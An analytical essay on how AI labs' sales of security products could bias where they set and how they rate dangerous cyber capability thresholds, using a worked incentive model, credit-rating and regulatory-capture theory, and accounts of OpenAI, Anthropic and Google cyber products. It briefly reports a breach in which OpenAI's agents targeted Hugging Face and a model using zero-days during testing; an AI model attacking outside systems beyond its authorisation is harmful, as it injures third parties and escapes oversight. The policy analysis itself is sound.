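# Commercial incentives and where AI labs set their dangerous cyber capability thresholds

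## What a cyber capability threshold is and why the seller sets it

A cyber capability threshold is a level of hacking ability at which an AI company has promised to treat a model as dangerous and add protections. The company that writes the threshold also judges whether its own models have reached it, and the leading companies now sell security products that rely on the same ability. On September 3, 2026, OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra, which its *Safety overview* (2026) describes as the company's first model to reach the level it calls Critical for cybersecurity. OpenAI's *Daybreak for Frontline Defenders* (2026), published the same day, pledges $1 billion in subsidised access to the company's security models and products, with training and support, for water utilities, local governments, community banks and similar bodies.

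When a company judges a model dangerous and starts selling on the same date, the timing does not show whether selling affects the judgment or, if it does, whether it makes the company slower or quicker to call a model dangerous. A company that sincerely expected attackers to have such models soon would also want to equip defenders at once.

### The basic terms

Frontier labs are the companies that train the most capable general-purpose AI models, chiefly OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind. The *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), a review guided by more than 100 experts, defines a general-purpose model as one that can do a wide variety of tasks. A model that drafts letters can also read program code, and one that reads code well enough will find mistakes in it.

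Some of those mistakes are security flaws. A zero-day is a flaw unknown to the people who could fix it. An exploit is code or a method that uses a flaw to make a system do what its owner did not allow. Suppose a web browser mishandles a certain kind of page, so that a specially written page can run commands on the visitor's computer. An attacker who discovers this flaw writes such a page and sends people the link, while the browser's maker would correct the code and ship an update. Both do the same work to find the flaw, and often for a while afterward, because a working exploit is the best proof that a flaw is serious. The ability to find and exploit flaws is called dual use because it serves both attack and defense.

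OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026), published two days before the model's release, describes a test in which Astra had to write exploits for flaws that were already public. While doing so, it found and used two zero-days. OpenAI was reporting both to the software's maintainers so that they could fix them, whereas a criminal with the same model would have kept them secret.

Labs deal with such abilities through safety frameworks, which are published policies on which dangerous abilities a lab looks for and what it will do when it finds them. A capability threshold is the level of ability at which a framework requires stronger safeguards. A rating is the lab's decision on whether a particular model has reached a threshold. For each model, the lab publishes a system card that gives its test results and the reasons for its release decision.

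A capability threshold specifies a skill but not how much harm would be too much. Other industries often state that limit directly. US aviation guidance, for example, sets the maximum probability of a failure that would prevent safe flight and landing at one in a billion per flight-hour. *Risk thresholds for frontier AI* (Koessler, Schuett and Anderljung, 2024) cites that figure but considers estimates of AI risk too unreliable for labs to rely on such numbers alone. It recommends that a lab state the risk it accepts, work out which capability would exceed that risk, and use that capability as the everyday trigger. As of 2024, Koessler and colleagues knew of no lab that had stated such a limit. *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds* (Anterola, Ball and colleagues, 2026) still described the labs' thresholds as ad hoc and thinly justified. Without a stated limit, an outsider examining a lab's motives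 has nothing to check its threshold against and cannot easily say whether it is too high or too low.

### Four decisions

A lab makes four separate decisions on which money could act:

1. The line: how much hacking ability the written threshold requires.
2. The rating: whether a given model has reached the line.
3. The consequences: what the lab must do, or stop doing, once a model has reached it.
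4. Access: who may still use the ability, and on what terms.

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) places all of these tasks under one chain of command. The Safety Advisory Group, an internal panel of company leaders, approves the account of possible harms on which the threshold is based, reviews the test results and recommends safeguards. The company's leadership can accept or reject its recommendations, and a committee of the board oversees the process.

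A lab can rewrite its own capability threshold. On August 7, 2026, OpenAI concluded that Astra might have critical cyber abilities. Eleven days later, OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) announced that the company would revise its framework to suit more capable models. The announcement was mostly about extra safeguards, so it isn't evidence that OpenAI was loosening the framework. Still, OpenAI was free to change the framework just as it was about to rate a model against it.

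Deciding whether a model has reached a threshold takes judgment. Testers have the model exploit known flaws, look for new ones, and attack cyber ranges, which are simulated computer networks. Anterola and colleagues draw on results from a range that requires 32 steps, and they warn that success there is not a direct estimate of success in real crime. OpenAI sets pass marks for its automated tests in advance, but its final decision also reflects "holistic judgment based on the totality of available evidence". Any sensible procedure would allow some discretion because, for instance, a model may score well on a test whose answers were in its training data, and someone has to notice. But that discretion could also allow a company to reach a conclusion that is convenient for it.

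A lab also has to use judgment in deciding what follows from a rating. OpenAI delayed parts of Astra's development and release while it strengthened protections, and then had to decide when they were good enough. That decision can matter more than the rating, because a lab that rates a model as dangerous but accepts weak safeguards protects the public less than the rating implies.

Access is the decision that frameworks cover least. *A Multi-Tiered AI Accessibility Model (MAIAM)* (2026) notes that the labs' frameworks and the main government rules set out what developers must do as ability rises but contain little on who may obtain that ability. The usual approach in cybersecurity is gated access, which means offering a model's strongest cyber abilities only to approved customers. OpenAI planned to open Astra's advanced security work first to a small group of testers and later to customers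 of Daybreak Blue, part of its programme for verified defenders.

Anterola and colleagues give a simple way to see why access deserves separate treatment. For each type of attack they estimate expected yearly harm as

*N* × *P* × *h*

where *N* is the number of attempts, *P* the chance that an attempt succeeds and *h* the harm when it does. They subtract the harm that would have occurred without AI, and multiply the remainder by a number for the way the lab releases the model. That number is 1 for a service open to the public. It falls below 1 for gated access, and can exceed 1 for a model that anyone may download, since people can then strip out its safety training. If gating brought the number down to 0.2 (a figure for illustration only), the same model with the same rating would do a fifth of the harm. The authors stress that their own inputs are provisional, and they regard the evidence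 on release conditions as the weakest part. But the structure is right: two labs could agree on a rating and still expose the public to very different risks.

Someone who looks at only one of these decisions may therefore miss the effect of commercial incentives on another. A lab eager for security customers might leave its threshold alone and rate its models honestly, but approve customers more readily, and a reader of its framework would see nothing unusual. Approvals are also harder to check from outside, because labs publish dated versions of their thresholds and the reasons for their ratings, but usually keep the approval of an individual customer private.

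### Why the labs judge themselves

No law assigned AI labs the job of setting these thresholds. *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025), by METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models, traces the history. METR introduced the idea of such policies in 2023, and several companies began publishing them voluntarily, starting that September. In May 2024, at a summit in Seoul, sixteen companies agreed to do the same, and four more joined later. By December 2025, twelve had published a policy, and nine of those policies contained capability thresholds. The Seoul commitments called on each company to set out the thresholds at which it would consider a risk intolerable, but did not supply any.

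Governments have set some thresholds of their own, but they based them on training compute, which is easier to measure than capability. The European Union's AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model poses systemic risk if its training took more than 10^25 arithmetic operations, and a 2023 US executive order, since revoked, set a reporting duty at 10^26. Koessler and colleagues consider such figures a useful first filter but a very imperfect guide to danger. Somebody has to test a model to learn what it can do, preferably before release and in a version that does not refuse dangerous requests. Only the lab has that version, unless it chooses to share it. Under its framework, OpenAI brings in outside evaluators when it judges that a release warrants deeper testing, provided suitable testers are available.

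So the labs held the models and the test results when no public body was equipped to judge either. This is a practical and fairly innocent explanation of how labs came to set their own thresholds, but it does not show that the arrangement is a good one. Koessler and colleagues consider regulators the most legitimate actors to decide how much risk is acceptable, and OpenAI's own *Democratic governance of frontier AI, part II* asks governments to strengthen public institutions so they can evaluate models before release.

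California's Senate Bill 53 requires large developers to publish a framework and to describe how they define and assess their thresholds. The EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI calls for signatories to define measurable tiers of risk, including at least one that the model has not reached. Both make the process more formal but still leave the developer to choose the threshold. The Dukakis Institute, a policy institute, credited OpenAI with disclosing facts about Astra against its own interest, but objected that the threshold, the scale and the assessment were all OpenAI's own.

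There is still a case for companies setting their own limits. Koessler and colleagues observe that once a product is finished, its developer has strong incentives to judge the risk acceptable. Fixing a limit beforehand makes this harder, but it also gives the company more reason to produce a low estimate of the risk. Their argument concerns limits on risk, but it also applies to limits on capability, where the pressure would shift from where the limit is set to how the model's capability is rated.

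### Why a cyber line is hard to draw

Even someone with no stake in the outcome would find the threshold hard to set. The Frontier Model Forum, the labs' industry body, points out that an ability that is advanced today may become ordinary defensive practice later. Finding a zero-day with little human help might look like a warning sign one year and a routine check before a software release the next. The software under attack also changes, as people find and fix old flaws and introduce new ones.

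Most labs define their thresholds partly by uplift, which is how much a model adds to what a person could do with other available tools. Uplift shrinks as the other tools improve. A lab might therefore restrict a model one year and justifiably relax the restriction the next, even though the model has not changed. The Forum says that terms such as "significant" or "meaningful" uplift leave each developer to decide how much is too much, and that there is little agreement on what counts as a well-protected target. As an industry body, it has some interest in presenting thresholds as a matter for expert discretion, but the threshold texts are plainly ambiguous.

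A threshold set too high can leave attackers with a powerful tool, while one set too low, or enforced with blunt safeguards, can deprive defenders of it. Bengio and colleagues warn that a model that refuses every security question also refuses people trying to patch their systems. OpenAI expected its checks on Astra to slow or stop some legitimate defensive work. A lab that loosens a restriction can therefore nearly always cite the benefit to defenders, and that benefit may well be real.

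### What would count as an effect

Suppose OpenAI had no security customers and no plans to acquire any, but was otherwise the same company with the same model and test results. The security business had an effect if, in that case, OpenAI would have set a different threshold, given the model a different rating, imposed different safeguards or admitted different users. A difference in either direction counts, whether or not anyone at the company was aware of the effect.

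Nobody can observe how OpenAI would rate its models if it did not sell security products. Comparing its ratings before and after it began selling them would not settle the question, even with better data, because the skill that makes a model worth selling to defenders also moves it toward the threshold. Sales and ratings would therefore rise together even if the raters were perfectly honest. Comparing labs is little better, because OpenAI, Anthropic and Google all have security businesses and differ in many other ways.

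Labs also have financial reasons outside the security business to release strong models. They want to release them whoever the buyers are, and The Standard's *OpenAI commits US1 billion to cyberdefense effort amid AI safety scrutiny* describes both OpenAI and Anthropic as preparing to list their shares. A lab could distort a rating to please investors without considering its security customers at all. The Next Web's *OpenAI puts $1bn behind cyber defence for water utilities and community banks* remarks that the timing of the pledge "invites questions", which is fair, but several explanations fit the timing equally well.

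An internal memo tying a rating to sales would be strong evidence of commercial influence, but no such memo is public. Its absence proves little, because commercial interests can affect a rating without anyone putting them in writing. For example, a team with two defensible readings of a test might choose the more comfortable one.

The remaining evidence is indirect, and each kind has a different gap. Economic theory helps to predict the direction of the pressure, but seldom its strength. Sales figures and launch dates show how much a lab stood to gain, and successive versions of a framework show when a threshold moved. A system card contains the reasoning from results to rating, but the lab writes it. Outside testers with access to the same model can catch a wrong rating, but they cannot tell an honest error from a convenient one. The closest thing to an experiment on the incentive itself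 comes from older industries with self-certification, in which the maker of a product, or someone the maker chooses and pays, judges whether it is safe enough. Researchers in those industries can sometimes compare inspectors the maker pays with inspectors it does not. How far their results apply to AI depends on how closely the arrangements match.

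## How a security business could move the threshold up or down

A lab that sells security products has financial reasons both to call a model dangerous and not to. Economic theory is useful for identifying these reasons, but it cannot predict in general which will have more influence.

Labs have more familiar reasons to delay rating a model as dangerous. A dangerous rating commits the lab to stronger safeguards, which take time to build, and a rival may release its own model in the meantime. The safeguards then get in customers' way, and a bank's security team may respond to repeated refusals by switching to a lab whose model answers. Governments can also impose export controls. In June 2026, executives and technical leaders from the United States and allied countries asked US officials to lift export control directives on two Anthropic models, Fable and Mythos, in an *Open Letter on Transparent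 AI Cyber Protections*. Any lab following that dispute could see how it might lose foreign customers if its models gained a reputation for dangerous ability.

But the same reputation also helps a lab sell its security products. Nolan (2026) reported in Fortune that when Anthropic announced Mythos in April 2026, it called the model too dangerous to release and limited it to a small group so that defenders would have time to strengthen their systems. Whatever the motive, such an announcement signals to security buyers that the lab has the strongest tool on the market. It also justifies gated access, which the lab can charge for, and makes the lab look responsible to governments, which are customers too. *Making AI Work for Cyber Defenders*, by CSIS, a Washington policy institute, gives two purposes for the limited previews that leading labs ran that spring, which were to let defenders upgrade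 their protections and to help show them the models' benefits. Outsiders would find the second purpose hard to distinguish from a sales demonstration.

A lab can also keep its threshold and its rating of a model unchanged but weaken the safeguards that a dangerous rating requires. If it decides that light filters are enough for approved customers, a dangerous rating does little harm to its business, so it has little reason to avoid giving one.

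### A worked example

A small model with invented numbers shows how these pressures combine. Suppose a lab believes there is a probability *p* that its new model is over the line. If the lab keeps quiet and the model really is over the line, harm follows and costs the lab *L* in lawsuits, lost business and so on. Keeping quiet therefore has an expected cost of *p* × *L*. Declaring the model dangerous has a cost that does not depend on *p*. It consists of *D*, the general cost of delay and safeguards, plus *S*, the security sales that the lab loses, minus *G*, the gated sales and credibility that it gains. The lab declares when keeping quiet would cost more, which means when

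*p* > (*D* + *S* − *G*) / *L*

| Invented case | *D* | *S* | *G* | *L* | Lab declares when *p* exceeds |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No security business | 100 | 0 | 0 | 400 | 0.25 |
| Declaring brings gated sales and credibility | 100 | 0 | 60 | 400 | 0.10 |
| Declaring loses security sales | 100 | 100 | 0 | 400 | 0.50 |
| Declaring does both | 100 | 100 | 60 | 400 | 0.35 |
| Lab softens the consequences of declaring | 40 | 0 | 0 | 400 | 0.10 |
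| Harm would also drive away security customers | 100 | 0 | 0 | 500 | 0.20 |

Suppose a lab thinks a model is 30 percent likely to be over the line. Without a security business, the lab declares the model dangerous. With 100 of security sales at risk, it does not, even if declaring would also bring in 60 of gated sales. If declaring brings in the gated sales without the losses, the lab declares this model and many weaker ones. If *G* grew as large as *D* and *S* together, the lab would profit from declaring any model dangerous, whatever its test results.

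The direction of the pressure depends on whether *S* is larger than *G*, which depends on how the lab sells. A lab loses sales by adding restrictions if its security customers use its ordinary public model, but may gain from them if it sells through a gated programme. Moving security customers from the public model to a gated one could therefore reverse a company's incentive, even if its values and staff stayed the same.

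A security business can also raise *L*. A company that hospitals pay for protection has more to lose than other companies if its model breaks into a hospital. In the example, adding 100 to *L* lowers the threshold from 0.25 to 0.20, so the business makes the lab more careful even though it sells no gated access.

Softening the consequences of a dangerous rating lowers the threshold to 0.10, as gated sales do. A lab that softened the consequences and a lab with gated sales would announce the rating at the same time and on the same evidence, but only the lab with gated sales would impose the full safeguards. An early rating is therefore poor evidence of caution unless one also knows what the lab did next.

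The model leaves out conscience, although some employees would refuse to sign a rating they believed false, whatever the incentive. It includes the credibility that a lab gains by declaring, but not the longer-term reputation for honesty that the lab could lose if outsiders caught it misrating an AI model that had done no harm. It treats *p* as an honest estimate, but people who prefer one answer may estimate 0.2 from test results that a neutral reader would put at 0.3. It also assumes that declaring prevents all of the loss. If the safeguards prevented only half of it, declaring would be worth half as much, and the basic bar would rise from 0.25 to 0.50.

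The most serious omission is harm to other people, since *L* counts only the lab's own losses. Suppose outsiders would lose a further 1,600. Counting everybody's losses against the same cost of declaring would justify a declaration whenever *p* exceeded 100/2,000, or 0.05. By that standard, even the lab with no security business declares far too late, and the lab whose threshold gated sales have lowered to 0.10 is closer to the right answer. A commercial motive can therefore push a judgment in the direction the public would want. This result depends on the invented numbers, and restrictions also harm outsiders when they slow defenders down, which would raise the public's threshold.

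This account also leaves out rivals. Uren (2026), in *Open-Weight Model Advances Make the Mythos Debate Moot*, discusses a June warning from the cybersecurity agencies of the Five Eyes, the intelligence alliance of the US, Britain, Canada, Australia and New Zealand. In Uren's reading, the agencies believe that nobody can limit strong hacking abilities to well-meaning users any longer. If attackers can download a comparable model, less of the harm depends on any one lab's decision. Customers the lab refuses can also go elsewhere, and gated access is worth less. These effects raise the bar for declaring that a model has crossed the threshold. A higher bar would be partly reasonable, because restricting one model achieves less when similar ones are freely available, but it would also suit a lab that wanted to sell without restrictions.

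### The theory of credit ratings

The closest published theory concerns credit rating agencies, which judge how likely an investment is to default. The company that sells the investment, called the issuer, pays the agency for its rating. *The Credit Ratings Game* (Bolton, Freixas and Shapiro, 2010) models this arrangement. The agency sets a fee, studies the investment and receives a private, imperfect signal of whether it is good or bad. It then shows the issuer a proposed rating. The issuer pays only if it wants the rating published, so a bad rating earns the agency nothing. If the investment later defaults, investors find out whether the agency lied. If it did, they ignore its later ratings and it loses its future profits.

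Bolton and colleagues show that the agency calls every investment good whenever the fee exceeds the profits it expects to lose from a damaged reputation. Suppose, using invented figures, that the agency's bad signals are right 90 percent of the time and bad investments default 20 percent of the time. Investors will catch 18 percent of its lies, so if its future profits are worth 1,000, the agency lies for any fee above 180. The AI lab in the worked example faces a similar choice between money now and a possible loss later.

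The paper also finds that rating agencies inflate ratings more in boom times, when more investors take ratings at face value and defaults are rarer. By the same reasoning, a lab plausibly has least to fear from a late rating when AI models have caused little visible harm. In the paper, more precise measurement has mixed effects because it makes lies easier to catch but also makes a good rating worth more to trusting investors. Better cyber tests might likewise make a lab's assurances more valuable as well as more accurate.

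Competition between agencies does not solve the problem either. With two agencies, an issuer can collect both opinions and publish only the more flattering one, and Bolton and colleagues find that investors and issuers together can end up worse off than with a single agency. Skreta and Veldkamp (2009), whose work they summarise, reach a related result in a model where every agency reports truthfully, but ratings of complicated products are noisy and the issuer chooses among them. This may be the most useful idea for AI, because cyber tests are noisy too. A lab can run a model several times with different tools, hire more than one outside tester, and give most weight to the results it likes, so the final rating could be wrong even if every tester is honest.

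The comparison with rating agencies has limits. A rating agency is at least a separate company from the issuer, while an AI lab rates its own product. Issuers always want a good rating, so the theory predicts error in one direction, but some of a lab's customers may pay more for a model that the lab has called dangerous. A default is also public and dated, while a hospital that loses its records to a hacker may never learn which model the hacker used. If investigators could trace harm to the lab only half the time, the expected *L* in the worked example would fall from 400 to 200, and the bar would rise from 0.25 to 0.50. The bar would rise by the same amount if the lab stood to lose 100 of security sales.

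Bolton and colleagues favour three remedies: paying the rating agency before it gives its opinion, publishing every rating an issuer obtains, and overseeing the agency's methods. Payment in advance removes the agency's reason to inflate ratings. Compulsory publication is added because issuers could still pick among ratings, and oversight because advance payment may weaken an agency's incentive to invest in accurate methods. An AI lab could adopt something similar by paying outside testers regardless of what they find and publishing the results of every test it runs, including those it sets aside.

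### Why "capture" is a loose fit

People who distrust the labs' thresholds often speak of regulatory capture, which means bending rules or their enforcement toward the regulated industry's interests and away from the public's. The idea owes most to the economist George Stigler, who argued in *The theory of economic regulation* (1971) that, as a rule, an industry acquires its regulation and shapes it mainly for its own benefit. Carrigan and Coglianese point out in *George J. Stigler, "The Theory of Economic Regulation"* that Stigler's article never uses the phrase.

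Stigler begins with the state's power to coerce, which private firms lack. An industry can use that power to obtain subsidies, keep out newcomers, hold back substitute products or fix prices. It will usually prefer keeping out newcomers to receiving subsidies, because subsidies would attract newcomers who would take a share. In the early 1930s, for example, Texas and Louisiana allowed trucks a payload of 14,000 pounds if they served only one railway station, but 7,000 pounds if they served two or more and so competed with trains. Across the states, Stigler found looser weight limits where farms had more trucks, where roads were better, and where longer rail journeys made trucks less of a threat to the railways.

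An AI lab's framework gives it no power to keep competitors off the market, so Anthropic cannot use its own threshold to block OpenAI or a free model from China. Stigler's argument would apply more strongly if governments wrote the labs' thresholds into law, for example by allowing only a few approved companies to offer models with strong hacking abilities. The Stimson Center's *We Can't Let the Mythos Moment Consolidate AI Power* raises a similar worry about the alarm that followed the Mythos release. Even under such a law, Stigler's rule would be a hypothesis to check. A retrospective in ProMarket, a University of Chicago publication, lists overclaiming first among the weaknesses of Stigler's article and cites the article's most famous sentence as the main example.

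Carpenter and Moss (2014), in *Preventing Regulatory Capture*, think scholars and journalists diagnose capture much too readily. They say anyone who alleges it should first give an account of the public interest that evidence or argument could defeat, then show that policy moved away from that interest and toward the industry's, and finally show that the industry intended this shift and acted effectively enough to have plausibly caused an appreciable part of it. Showing that the industry had a motive or benefited is not enough.

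Their example of weak evidence is an 1892 letter in which the lawyer Richard Olney advised a railway president not to seek the abolition of the new Interstate Commerce Commission. Olney expected the commission to adopt the railways' view as it aged. Scholars have cited the letter ever since as proof of early capture, but it shows only that one observer with a stake in the outcome predicted capture. Many current remarks about AI labs are equally weak evidence.

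The tests of Carpenter and Moss give odd results when applied to a lab that regulates itself. Carpenter suggests in ProMarket that statutes can serve as one measure of the public interest, but a voluntary framework has no statute behind it, and labs have seldom said how much risk they consider acceptable. A shift in policy is easier to establish, since labs publish successive versions of their frameworks. The requirement of intent and action is demanding in an ordinary case, but a change to a lab's framework almost always meets it, because the lab writes the framework and changes it deliberately. The test was not designed to show whether the lab had commercial reasons for the change, which is what an outsider wants to know.

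Some of Carpenter and Moss's vocabulary is still useful. They call capture "corrosive" when firms weaken rules that burden them, as a lab does if it softens the consequences of a rating. They call capture "weak" when it makes a rule less valuable but still leaves the public better off than having no rule, which might well be true of a framework influenced by sales interests. They also discuss "cultural" capture, in which regulators come to think like the industry without fully noticing, but they count this as capture only if firms set out to cause it. A lab's raters could adopt the outlook of its sales staff without anyone intending it, and the rating would be affected just as much. "Conflict of interest" is a better name for the labs' position because it doesn't presuppose that anyone intends to distort the rating.

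### Opposite accusations

On August 27, 2026, OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and other companies published an open letter on cyber defence. According to The Philadelphia Inquirer's *OpenAI, Anthropic, others urge cyber defense action as AI models improve* (2026), the letter had more than 100 corporate signatories and followed several breaches involving advanced models, including one in July in which OpenAI's agents targeted the AI company Hugging Face. Critics attacked the letter from both sides.

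Some thought the companies were taking the danger too lightly in their own conduct. *Big Tech Sends Hypocritical AI 'Warning' Letter*, from the consumer group Public Citizen, accused the signatories of fighting to weaken or block critical safeguards while warning everyone else. In the worked example's terms, such lobbying keeps *D* low. But the complaint is about laws, and a company could oppose a law and still rate its models honestly.

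Others accused the companies of selling fear. In *Security Leaders Discuss OpenAI's Call for Collaboration on Cyber Defense* (Alger, 2026), John Gallagher, a vice president at the security company Viakoo, said it was easy to be cynical about a company that releases ever more capable models while warning that only months remain to prevent disaster. He compared this to "an arsonist selling fire extinguishers." He also suspected that the letter shifted liability from AI developers to the organisations that attackers were about to hit.

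In the same comments, however, Gallagher called the letter's technical premise sound and wanted urgent action. Comparing the labs to arsonists also implies that the danger is real. The complaint is that labs create a hazard and then profit from the cure, which a lab could do even if it set its threshold perfectly and rated every model correctly. That is a serious complaint about the business, but it isn't evidence about the ratings.

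Chris Hughes of Noma Security, another contributor to Alger's article, pointed out that many signatories sell cloud services, AI models or security products, so they gain when businesses make security a priority. The security blog flyingpenguin found no hospital, water utility or government among the signatories, although the letter named hospitals and water plants as likely victims. Both observations establish a commercial motive, but Hughes, who also works for a security vendor, still expected widespread AI-enabled attacks.

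Other critics doubted the danger itself. Heidy Khlaaf, chief AI scientist at the AI Now Institute, criticised Anthropic's announcement for "purposely vague language that obscures evidence" and asked whether the company wanted more investment without scrutiny, in remarks reproduced in *Anthropic's Mythos and the PR battle over AI risk*. Newport argued in *Is Claude Mythos "Terrifying" or Just Hype?* that the ability was not new. Anthropic had already credited an earlier model, Opus 4.6, with finding more than 500 exploitable zero-days, and Mythos scored 83.1 percent on one well-known security benchmark, compared with 66.6 percent for Opus 4.6.

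Khlaaf's objection is the stronger of the two, because outsiders cannot check a claim about a model they cannot use. Newport's figures can support the opposite conclusion. A rise from 66.6 to 83.1 percent means the model failed about half as often, and an existing ability can become dangerous as it improves. CSIS concluded that the spring 2026 models could carry out operations that had previously required skilled people.

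The labs give all these critics much the same answer, which is that attackers will soon have these abilities, so defenders need them first. In OpenAI's *A call for collective action on cyber defense*, the text of the August letter, the signatories describe a "defenders' window" in which AI can help fix weaknesses that have built up over years. Google (2026) told a US House committee in June that it had long expected attackers to misuse AI and had for years used its own tools, such as CodeMender, to find and fix flaws in open-source software. Anthropic gave the same reason for restricting Mythos.

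The answer is convincing for software that its maker can fix quickly. It is weaker for the machinery that runs water and power systems, where, as Gallagher pointed out, operators have to schedule downtime, coordinate many devices and worry that one of them will not restart. Finding a flaw early is little help to a utility that needs months to repair it. The answer also can't settle questions about motive, because it can justify both restricting a model and later loosening the restriction.

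The accusation of greed can also be made to fit any rating. If a critic attributes an early rating to marketing and a late one to fear of losing sales, no rating could count in the lab's favour. Critics can avoid this by saying beforehand what a commercial effect would look like.

### Four predictions

If security revenue affects the labs' decisions, the consequences of rating a model dangerous should become milder as that revenue grows. A lab might keep its threshold where it was but replace a promise to withhold a model with a promise to release it under safeguards, or lower the standard that the safeguards must meet. Improved safeguards could also explain such a change, and that explanation would be more believable if the lab had published tests of the new safeguards before relaxing the rule.

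Ratings should also lag behind outside tests, with independent testers demonstrating an ability before the lab acknowledges that its model has reached the relevant threshold. If labs instead declare a threshold reached before outside testers can confirm it, that would suggest gated sales and credibility matter more to them than lost customers. A fair comparison takes care because outside testers may receive a model late, work with less computing power or measure something slightly different from the lab's threshold.

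If a security business influences how labs restrict a model, they should tend to offer access through paid tiers. A company concerned only with attackers might withhold the capability from everyone or give it free to the people who maintain important software, while a company that hoped to profit from the restriction would sell access to customers. Free and subsidised access, such as the $1 billion that OpenAI has pledged, counts against this prediction, though less so if the recipients later become ordinary customers. The admission rules also matter, particularly whether a small organisation with a great need can get access as easily as a large one with a budget.

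Finally, if security sales influence thresholds, labs should be expected to treat cyber abilities more loosely than biological ones. Defenders will pay for a model that can break into their own systems, while there is no comparable market for help with making a pathogen. Comparing the two within one company holds a good deal constant, because the same staff judge both risks under one framework. But the risks also differ in ways unrelated to sales. A software maker can sometimes fix a flaw within days, whereas a vaccine takes far longer, and the worst biological attack could kill many more people, so a lab with no security customers would probably be more relaxed about cyber too. The prediction is therefore best tested on changes over time. It would gain support if a lab relaxed its cyber rules around the launch of a security product, left the matching biological rules alone, and offered no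 new evidence about the harm that either ability could do.

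## What the labs sell to defenders and what it earns

OpenAI announced its first security product on October 30, 2025, and Anthropic followed on February 20, 2026. Each company now sells a scanner that checks customers' code with a publicly available model, as well as a separate model sold only to approved customers. Restrictions on public models would hurt sales of the scanners (*S* in the worked example) and help sales of the reserved models (*G*).

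### Scanners that run on public models

OpenAI's first product for defenders, Aardvark, is an agent, a model that carries out a long task by itself. OpenAI's *Introducing Aardvark* describes how the agent reads all of a customer's code and writes an account of what the software has to protect. It checks each new change against that account and tries to trigger any suspected flaw in an isolated copy. It then attaches a proposed fix for a person to review. In OpenAI's tests, Aardvark found 92 percent of the known or planted flaws.

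OpenAI renamed the agent Codex Security on March 6, 2026, and opened it to ChatGPT Pro, Enterprise, Business and Edu subscribers, with the first month free. OpenAI reported that over the previous 30 days the agent had scanned 1.2 million code changes and found 792 critical flaws and 10,561 high-severity ones.

Anthropic's first scanner, Claude Code Security, does much the same job. According to Anthropic's *Making frontier cybersecurity capabilities available to defenders* (2026), it looks for flaws that depend on context, which older tools miss because they search for known patterns. Anthropic first offered it to business customers as a limited preview. By early May, the company had a scanner called Claude Security in public beta.

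SiliconANGLE's *Cybersecurity stocks drop after Anthropic debuts Claude Code Security* (2026) reported that shares in several large security companies fell on the day the product launched. Bloomberg Government's *OpenAI Releases AI Agent Security Tool for Research Preview* (2026) suggested that Codex Security could reduce demand for older security firms. The fall in share prices suggests that investors expected the labs to take customers from those firms, but it is weak evidence of how many.

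### Models reserved for approved customers

OpenAI's *Introducing Trusted Access for Cyber* (2026) describes a programme, begun on February 5, that lets customers use models for riskier security work once they prove their identity. OpenAI's stated reason was that a request to find flaws in code reads the same whether it comes from the code's owner or an attacker. Research teams that needed a more permissive model could ask for an invitation.

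OpenAI's *Strengthening cyber resilience as AI capabilities advance* (2025) had announced the programme two months earlier. OpenAI also said there that it would plan as though every new model might reach High, the level below Critical in its framework, and invited applications to try Aardvark. Checking customers' identities was therefore both a safeguard and part of a product from the start.

On April 14, OpenAI's *Trusted access for the next era of cyber defense* (2026) announced further tiers and GPT-5.4-Cyber, a model trained to refuse fewer security requests. OpenAI planned to admit thousands of individuals and hundreds of teams. Axios' *OpenAI opens powerful cyber tools to verified users* (2026) described this as a shift from restricting what models do to checking who uses them.

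OpenAI grouped these products under the name Daybreak on May 11, and Engadget covered the launch under the headline *Daybreak is OpenAI's response to Anthropic's Claude Mythos*. OpenAI's *Expanding Daybreak as the Cyber Defense Window Narrows* (2026) describes the two current tiers, which date from August 10. Daybreak Blue gives approved defenders OpenAI's general-purpose models without the filters that normally screen security requests. It is meant for work such as reviewing code, studying malicious software and responding to break-ins. Daybreak Red adds models trained specially for finding zero-days, building exploits and attacking systems with the owner's permission. Applicants for either tier must pass identity checks, attest that their work is authorised and accept monitoring.

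Anthropic began with a much shorter list of customers. In early April it launched Project Glasswing, which gave selected organisations Claude Mythos Preview, the model it had decided not to release to the public. Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* lists Apple, Cisco, CrowdStrike, JPMorganChase and the Linux Foundation among the launch partners, and more than 40 other organisations were also given access. The company promised up to $100 million in usage credits and $4 million in donations to open-source security groups. Split evenly among the first 50 or so participants, the credits would come to about $2 million each.

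In June, Anthropic's *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026) announced about 150 new organisations in more than 15 countries, bringing the total to about 200. An Anthropic spokesperson told BNN Bloomberg (2026) that they included government bodies. For most partners, Anthropic estimated that a major attack on their code could affect more than 100 million people. Choosing partners by how many people an attack could affect is a sensible way to protect the most people with a few hundred places, but a small-town water utility could never qualify and would have to wait for its suppliers to pass on the fixes.

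Google's security business is older and broader. In November 2024 it reported that its Big Sleep agent had found a flaw in SQLite, a widely used database, and in October 2025 it introduced CodeMender, which also writes fixes. In March 2025 it agreed to pay $32 billion for Wiz, a company that protects data and software held in the cloud. The price shows commercial interest more clearly than anything OpenAI or Anthropic has announced, but Google wanted Wiz for its cloud business, and the deal had little to do with its AI models' hacking skill.

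The companies also sell one another's models. Google, Microsoft and Amazon are Glasswing partners, and all three offer Mythos Preview to participants through their cloud services. Wiz is one of OpenAI's Daybreak partners. Amazon has sold GPT-5.6-Cyber, the model behind Daybreak Red, since August 12, but only to customers OpenAI has approved, according to AWS's *Daybreak Red*. Microsoft and Amazon have their own published safety frameworks and sell security products, so they face the same conflict of interest, and they can also earn money from a rival's gated model.

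### What permission costs

The labs charge by the token, a unit of text somewhat shorter than a word. In August 2026, OpenAI listed Blue at the same price as GPT-5.6 Sol, the general-purpose model underlying it. The last column below shows the cost of a hypothetical scan in which the model reads 10 million tokens and writes 1 million.

| Model | Price per million tokens read | Price per million tokens written | Invented scan |
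|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol, through Blue | $4.00 | $20.00 | $60 |
| GPT-5.6-Cyber, through Red | $12.50 | $75.00 | $200 |
| GPT-5.6-Cyber, from Amazon | $13.75 | $82.50 | $220 |
| Claude Mythos Preview | $25.00 | $125.00 | $375 |

Customers who pay more for Red get a model that is better at some tasks. In OpenAI's tests, GPT-5.6-Cyber was better than Sol at turning known flaws into exploits, finding zero-days and judging their severity. But Sol scored higher on another test of finding and reporting flaws, which OpenAI attributes to GPT-5.6-Cyber sometimes writing shorter and less detailed reports. Sol also did better on a harder exploit test under the standard limits.

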